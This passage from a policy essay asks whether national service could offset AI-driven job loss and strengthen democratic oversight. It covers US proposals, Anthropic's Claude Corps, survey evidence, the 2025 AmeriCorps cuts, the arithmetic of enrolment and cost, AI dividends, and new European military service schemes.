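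Requiring people to attend an assembly would not make anyone act on its recommendations. British Columbia addressed this problem in 2004 by letting a randomly selected assembly write a proposal for a new voting system, which went straight to a referendum. Nearly 58% of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

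## Could national service work as a response to AI job loss?

National service could give some young Americans useful work if AI keeps reducing entry-level hiring, but it would grow too slowly to do much for democratic oversight in the next few years. AmeriCorps and similar programmes take about 2% of each age group. Even if every 18-year-old served from 2028, people who had served would not make up half the electorate until about 2060. Most people who proposed service in 2026 wanted to give young people jobs and a sense of purpose, rather than to strengthen democratic oversight.

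### Jobs, trades and belonging

In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (2026), Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, and Josh Waldman make an economic case for national service. They want the government to pay for more service jobs for people in their twenties now, and to prepare to add many more if hiring keeps falling. They argue that young workers need experience and judgment to be harder to replace with AI, but can't get either without a first job. A service year would supply some of both, along with a sense of purpose.

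They also want to prevent lasting damage to careers. Graduates who start work in a recession earn less for at least 10 to 15 years, according to a research review they quote. But the studies in that review measure the harm a recession does, and a service year might not undo it.

In *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jason Mangone and Vicky Hausman put more weight on belonging. They report that 30% of Americans under 30 often feel isolated and that one in five has no community where they feel they belong. They propose service built around apprenticeships and skilled trades, leading to careers in fields such as construction, energy and healthcare. Their main precedents are two Great Depression programmes: the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed more than 3 million men, and the even larger Works Progress Administration (WPA).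 The WPA hired unemployed adults, many with families to support, so it's a better precedent for a public jobs programme than for a year of service in early adulthood.

Other supporters emphasise careers. In *I spent years running AmeriCorps* (2026), Michael Smith calls service the best job training in America. Voices for National Service, a coalition of service groups, argues in *Powering Workforce Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026) for modernising AmeriCorps instead of creating new agencies. The National Governors Association's *Service from All, Opportunity for All* describes service as a strategy for jobs and communities that also forms bonds between different kinds of people. The governors want 1 million Americans to serve each year within a decade.

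Bennett argues for service most explicitly on civic grounds. Nearly four in five former members told her organisation that they were likely to have fruitful conversations with people they disagree with, compared with 52% before their service. This is weak evidence of a change, for the same reasons as her voting figures. She doesn't expect much federal help soon and thinks states and local groups will have to show what service can do.

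A proposal published by Harvard's Ash Center comes closest to oversight. It calls for a network of former AmeriCorps members that would rebuild trust in government and strengthen civic participation. Participation would help oversight, but more trust in government could make people less watchful. None of these proposals would train members to investigate a company or question an official.

### Anthropic's Claude Corps

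Anthropic is paying for a small service programme called Claude Corps. It will place 1,000 people early in their careers with at least 400 non-profits, where they will spend a year helping staff use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic scheduled the first 100 fellows to start in October 2026. Fellows earn $85,000, and the company has committed an initial $150 million, or about $150,000 per fellow.

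Anthropic plans to measure how far hosts have advanced their missions and how fellows' skills and career prospects develop. It has announced no plan to measure civic effects, though it could add this fairly easily. If it chose the remaining 900 fellows by lottery from qualified applicants, and also surveyed 900 applicants who lost the lottery, it could reliably detect a civic effect as small as about 0.13 standard deviations.

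Claude Corps teaches young people to use Anthropic's product, which is an awkward way to prepare them to oversee the company. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly and do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Claude Corps doesn't prevent governments from doing either. A food bank may gain a lot from a skilled fellow, but the programme doesn't help outsiders check what Anthropic builds.

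### The 7-to-1 survey

In a survey of more than 3,000 people, Americans preferred earning support through national service to receiving direct payments by 7 to 1. Both organisations behind the survey have an interest in the result. The American Service Project, which Hausman founded and leads, campaigns for national service as part of the response to AI. Its partner, More in Common, is a group that studies political division, and Mangone directs its American branch. The group promotes the findings as a case for service.

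The survey's framing probably increased support for service. In More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty*, the service option includes financial support and job training, while the alternative is direct financial assistance. People who wanted training had a reason to choose service even if they cared little about serving. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a separate poll in which Americans also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. The 7-to-1 result may therefore reflect a preference for paid work in general. Respondents in Ramamurti's poll also wanted the public to share in AI companies' profits, so many people may not see work and payments as alternatives.

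Support also depends on service being voluntary. More than eight in ten Democrats and Republicans backed voluntary, mainly civilian programmes, but Americans opposed mandatory service. Support was lower among Generation Z, the group most likely to serve, than among older people, at 65%.

More in Common suggests that fear of AI could strengthen support for national service, but its survey gives little reason to expect a large increase. Among people who thought AI was very likely to replace jobs within three to five years, 42% strongly supported service, barely more than the roughly four in ten Democrats and Republicans who did so overall.

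### Cuts to AmeriCorps

Public support did not protect AmeriCorps in 2025. On 25 April the agency, which the Trump administration had ordered to shrink, ended 1,031 grants worth $396.5 million and suspended 30,393 members, according to its inspector general's *Review of National Service Trust* (AmeriCorps OIG, 2026). It had already sent its residential teams home and put almost 85% of its staff on leave. The White House budget office also withheld about $197 million, most of it until late August. The inspector general's *AmeriCorps' FY 2025 Grantmaking* (2026) found that some local organisations gave up their programmes while they waited.

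State officials won much of this back in court. A coalition of 23 attorneys general and two governors forced the administration to reinstate nearly $400 million in programmes and release more than $184 million in other funds, according to *Attorney General Mayes Secures Settlement Blocking Federal Government from Repeating AmeriCorps Cuts* (Arizona Attorney General). The settlement also bars the administration from dismantling the agency again without warning. Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI two months later, co-led the coalition and announced the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement to Protect AmeriCorps* (California Attorney General, 2026). National service depended on courts and elected officials in this case, whereas the argument for service is that it would support them.

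AmeriCorps has not fully recovered. Since 2019, monthly enrolment from January to April has usually been between 34,000 and 46,000, but in 2026 it reached only 29,000. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $107.7 million, 91% less than the $1.253 billion enacted for 2026, according to Voices for National Service. A House committee approved $1.22 billion. AmeriCorps will probably survive, but proposals to make it many times larger would have to expand an agency that is still trying to avoid cuts.

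### How much could service change a generation?

AmeriCorps and its sister programmes offer places to about 75,000 young people a year, by Sperling and Waldman's figure. American births peaked at 4.31 million in 2007, according to *Births in United States Dropped Slightly in 2025, CDC Says* (NTD), and fell to 3.61 million in 2025, according to *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (CDC, 2026), so four million is a fair round number for each one-year age group reaching adulthood in the next decade. The 75,000 places would cover 1.9% of one such group. Measured in full years of service, the share would be smaller if the count includes short placements, because AmeriCorps terms can be as short as 100 hours, while a full-time term is 1,700.

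The average change in a generation is the share who serve multiplied by the average effect on those who do. The table uses an effect of 0.25 SD, about what the matched AmeriCorps study found for confidence in leading a community effort, and one of 0.05 SD, which the randomised youth corps trial found on a similar question. The true effect in that trial could easily have been zero.

| People serving each year | Share of an age group of 4 million | Average change if serving adds 0.25 SD | Average change if serving adds 0.05 SD |
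|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (about the present number) | 1.9% | 0.005 SD | 0.001 SD |
| 1 million (the governors' goal) | 25% | 0.06 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 4 million (everyone) | 100% | 0.25 SD | 0.05 SD |

At the programme's present size, even the larger effect would shift answers to an evenly divided yes-or-no question by about a quarter of a percentage point. A million places would shift them by about 3 points, and universal service by about 12. These estimates leave out any influence former members have on friends and neighbours, which could make the true change larger. They also assume that a programme more than 50 times larger would work as well as the present one, which seems optimistic, since it would need to find supervisors and useful projects for everyone.

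### A thirty-year wait

Universal service would take about three decades to reach half the electorate. Roughly 245 million Americans are eligible to vote, so half is about 122 million people. At 4 million a year, reaching them would take 31 years, and a little longer once the smaller age groups born in the 2020s reach adulthood. A programme that started in 2028 would reach half the electorate around 2060. The governors' million a year would never reach half, because it would include only a quarter of each age group.

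The expected timelines for AI are much shorter. More in Common asked people about job losses within three to five years, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if AI took a decade longer than expected, service would come too late to change most voters before AI changed most jobs. After five years of universal service, about 8% of eligible voters would have served. If service changed participants by an average of 0.25 SD, the average across all eligible voters would have shifted by 0.02 SD.

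To reach half the electorate in five years, the government would have to enrol more than 24 million people a year, about one in seven workers. Governments can set up camps quickly. The Civilian Conservation Corps enrolled about 250,000 men within a few months in 1933, but that is only about a hundredth of the number required.

Reaching half the electorate may be the wrong goal, though. People can check a council's accounts or ask a regulator awkward questions without every voter becoming more trusting. If spread evenly, 75,000 members a year would give each of the roughly 3,100 American counties about 24. If those members learned to scrutinise local government, a small programme might help oversight more than a huge one that made everybody slightly more confident. It could also start within a year or two, but such training is still untested.

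### What would a compulsory year cost?

Only a legal requirement would bring every 18-year-old into national service. Trump voters who objected to mandatory service told More in Common that they valued individual freedom and did not trust the federal government to run it. Mandatory service might also be unconstitutional, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, but it has never decided whether Congress may require civilian service from everyone.

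The best argument for compulsion is that volunteers tend to be people who need the programme least. The Spanish lottery changed the outlook of men who would otherwise have stayed at home. Most Americans accept compulsory jury duty, but a trial usually takes days, far less than a year of national service.

Cappo (2026) goes further in *The Case for Compulsory National Service*, proposing 18 to 36 months of service in mixed groups away from home. People who completed it would get free college, health care and a guaranteed public job. Anyone who refused would lose these benefits and have the refusal marked on their record. The plan has the distant postings and mixed groups that seemed to matter in Spain. But the penalty would fall mainly on people who could not pay for college or health care themselves. Richer families could afford to let their children refuse, so the programme might lose much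 of its mixing between classes.

Cost is a more practical obstacle. At $15 an hour, Maryland's minimum for its service members, a 1,700-hour year costs $25,500 in pay, and the state's $6,000 completion award brings the total to $31,500. For 4 million people that is $126 billion a year, about 100 times the AmeriCorps budget, before any spending on housing, training or supervision. The value of the work would offset some of this, and one randomised evaluation found that youth corps roughly paid for themselves. But the best projects would presumably come first, so places added later would be worth less.

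Members also give up what they could have earned elsewhere. Someone who could make $20 an hour would lose $2,500 over a Maryland-style year, after counting the award. The loss is greater on a smaller allowance. In *Biden Should Invest in Communities, Not More Community Service*, Oamek (2022) criticises AmeriCorps for paying less than the minimum wage and argues for public sector jobs instead. Compulsory service can also delay a career. Imbens and van der Klaauw (1995) found that former Dutch conscripts earned about 5% less than other men roughly ten years after serving.

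This objection weakens as jobs disappear, because a person who would otherwise be unemployed gives up very little by serving. It is therefore a good argument against making everyone serve while most young people can find work, but has little force against Sperling and Waldman's plan, which would expand as hiring fell.

### Could a government misuse it, or AI replace it?

A government that controls a year of every young person's life could try to shape their politics, as the experience of Argentina's conscripts suggests. AmeriCorps has some protection because it works largely through state commissions and local charities, and it bars members from political activity. A national programme could divide control in the same way. But the events of 2025 show that the president has a lot of power even over a decentralised programme, because the charities depended on federal money. Local control also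 has a drawback, because members who serve near home meet fewer people from other parts of the country.

AI may also take over some of the work that service members do. AmeriCorps members tutor children and help low-income people prepare their taxes, and AI systems can already do much of both. Mangone and Hausman reply that service should concentrate on work where human presence is the point, such as care and teaching. Disaster relief and house building will probably also take longer to automate than office tasks.

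A programme could keep people in jobs that machines do better, for the social contact, but members would probably notice that their work wasn't needed. If job loss damages trust mainly through lost status, as the evidence on unemployment suggests, a year of unneeded work would do little to restore that trust. The governors insist that service is "not make-work volunteering", but that promise would get harder to keep for 4 million people a year as AI improved.

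### Full employment and AI dividends

National service would bring people into contact with one another but give them very little leverage over the government. When AmeriCorps suspended more than 30,000 members, their tutoring and building stopped. This put little visible pressure on the administration, and the funding was restored through lawsuits.

Cappo is unusual in trying to create leverage, though he would do it through the guaranteed jobs and health care. Workers who could always get a decent public job would have less to fear from being fired and could demand more from private employers. This is plausible, but a government could offer such jobs without requiring anyone to serve first. The guarantee would also give people less leverage over the government than over private employers, because the government would be paying their wages.

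In *On AI* (2026), Sperling himself now argues that policy should aim for full employment, a broader goal than service. He criticises plans for a basic income or an "AI dividend", an equal payment to everyone from the gains of AI. Full employment would do more than service to preserve contact and leverage while it lasted. A job can bring decades of contact with colleagues instead of one year, and employers who are short of workers have to listen to them. But if AI could do nearly everything more cheaply, full employment would depend on public jobs that the government could do without, and workers would be almost as easy to ignore as service members.

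A dividend would reach people of all ages immediately. The $126 billion that universal service would cost in pay and awards would give each American adult about $470 a year, so a dividend large enough to live on would need far more money. A dividend would not bring people into contact with each other, but it might support trust by making them more secure, as Finland's basic income trial suggests, and give everyone a reason to watch how AI companies pay their taxes.

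Alaska, which Sperling mentions as a model for these plans, shows why relying on a dividend is risky. The state has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. Alaskans have fought over the amount ever since, so the dividend does get people to follow the budget. An AI dividend would need firmer legal protection, and workers would need to win it while they still had leverage.

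A government could combine these policies by paying a modest dividend, trying to keep employment high and offering service places to young people who couldn't find a first job. Service would then be a fairly small part of the response, which fits the evidence better than using service to replace work for a whole generation.

### New military service in Europe

European governments have been expanding national service much faster than the United States has, because they fear Russia. None of the main schemes is a response to AI or to falling trust.

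| Country | What changed | Who serves |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Parliament voted in October 2025 to bring back two months of compulsory training | Men, with a civilian alternative for objectors |
| Denmark | Women who turn 18 from July 2025 enter the draft lottery; service grows from 4 months to 11 in 2026 | Volunteers first, then men and women chosen by lot |
| France | The president announced a ten-month military service in November 2025, with 3,000 places planned for 2026 | Volunteers |
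| Germany | From 2026, men born in 2008 or later must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve | Volunteers, unless parliament later votes for compulsion |

The newer schemes may have quite different civic effects from older conscription. Croatia's training is about as long as basic training in Norway, where men's attitudes towards women improved but the improvement faded within six months after training. The French and German schemes take volunteers, who may already trust the state more than other people do. Denmark's longer service gives recruits more time together, but unlike the men in the Danish lottery survey, they will also be preparing for a possible war.

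No government appears to have designed its scheme to measure effects on trust or civic activity, but researchers could still learn something from those in Croatia, Germany and Denmark. Croatia began with men born in 2007, so researchers could compare men born in January 2007 with those born a month earlier. Germany's law allows a random draw if parliament introduces compulsory service and there are more eligible men than places. Denmark already draws lots and could provide the first lottery evidence on women, but volunteers have recently filled nearly all its places. The draw will be informative only if the larger army runs short of volunteers and has to conscript others.
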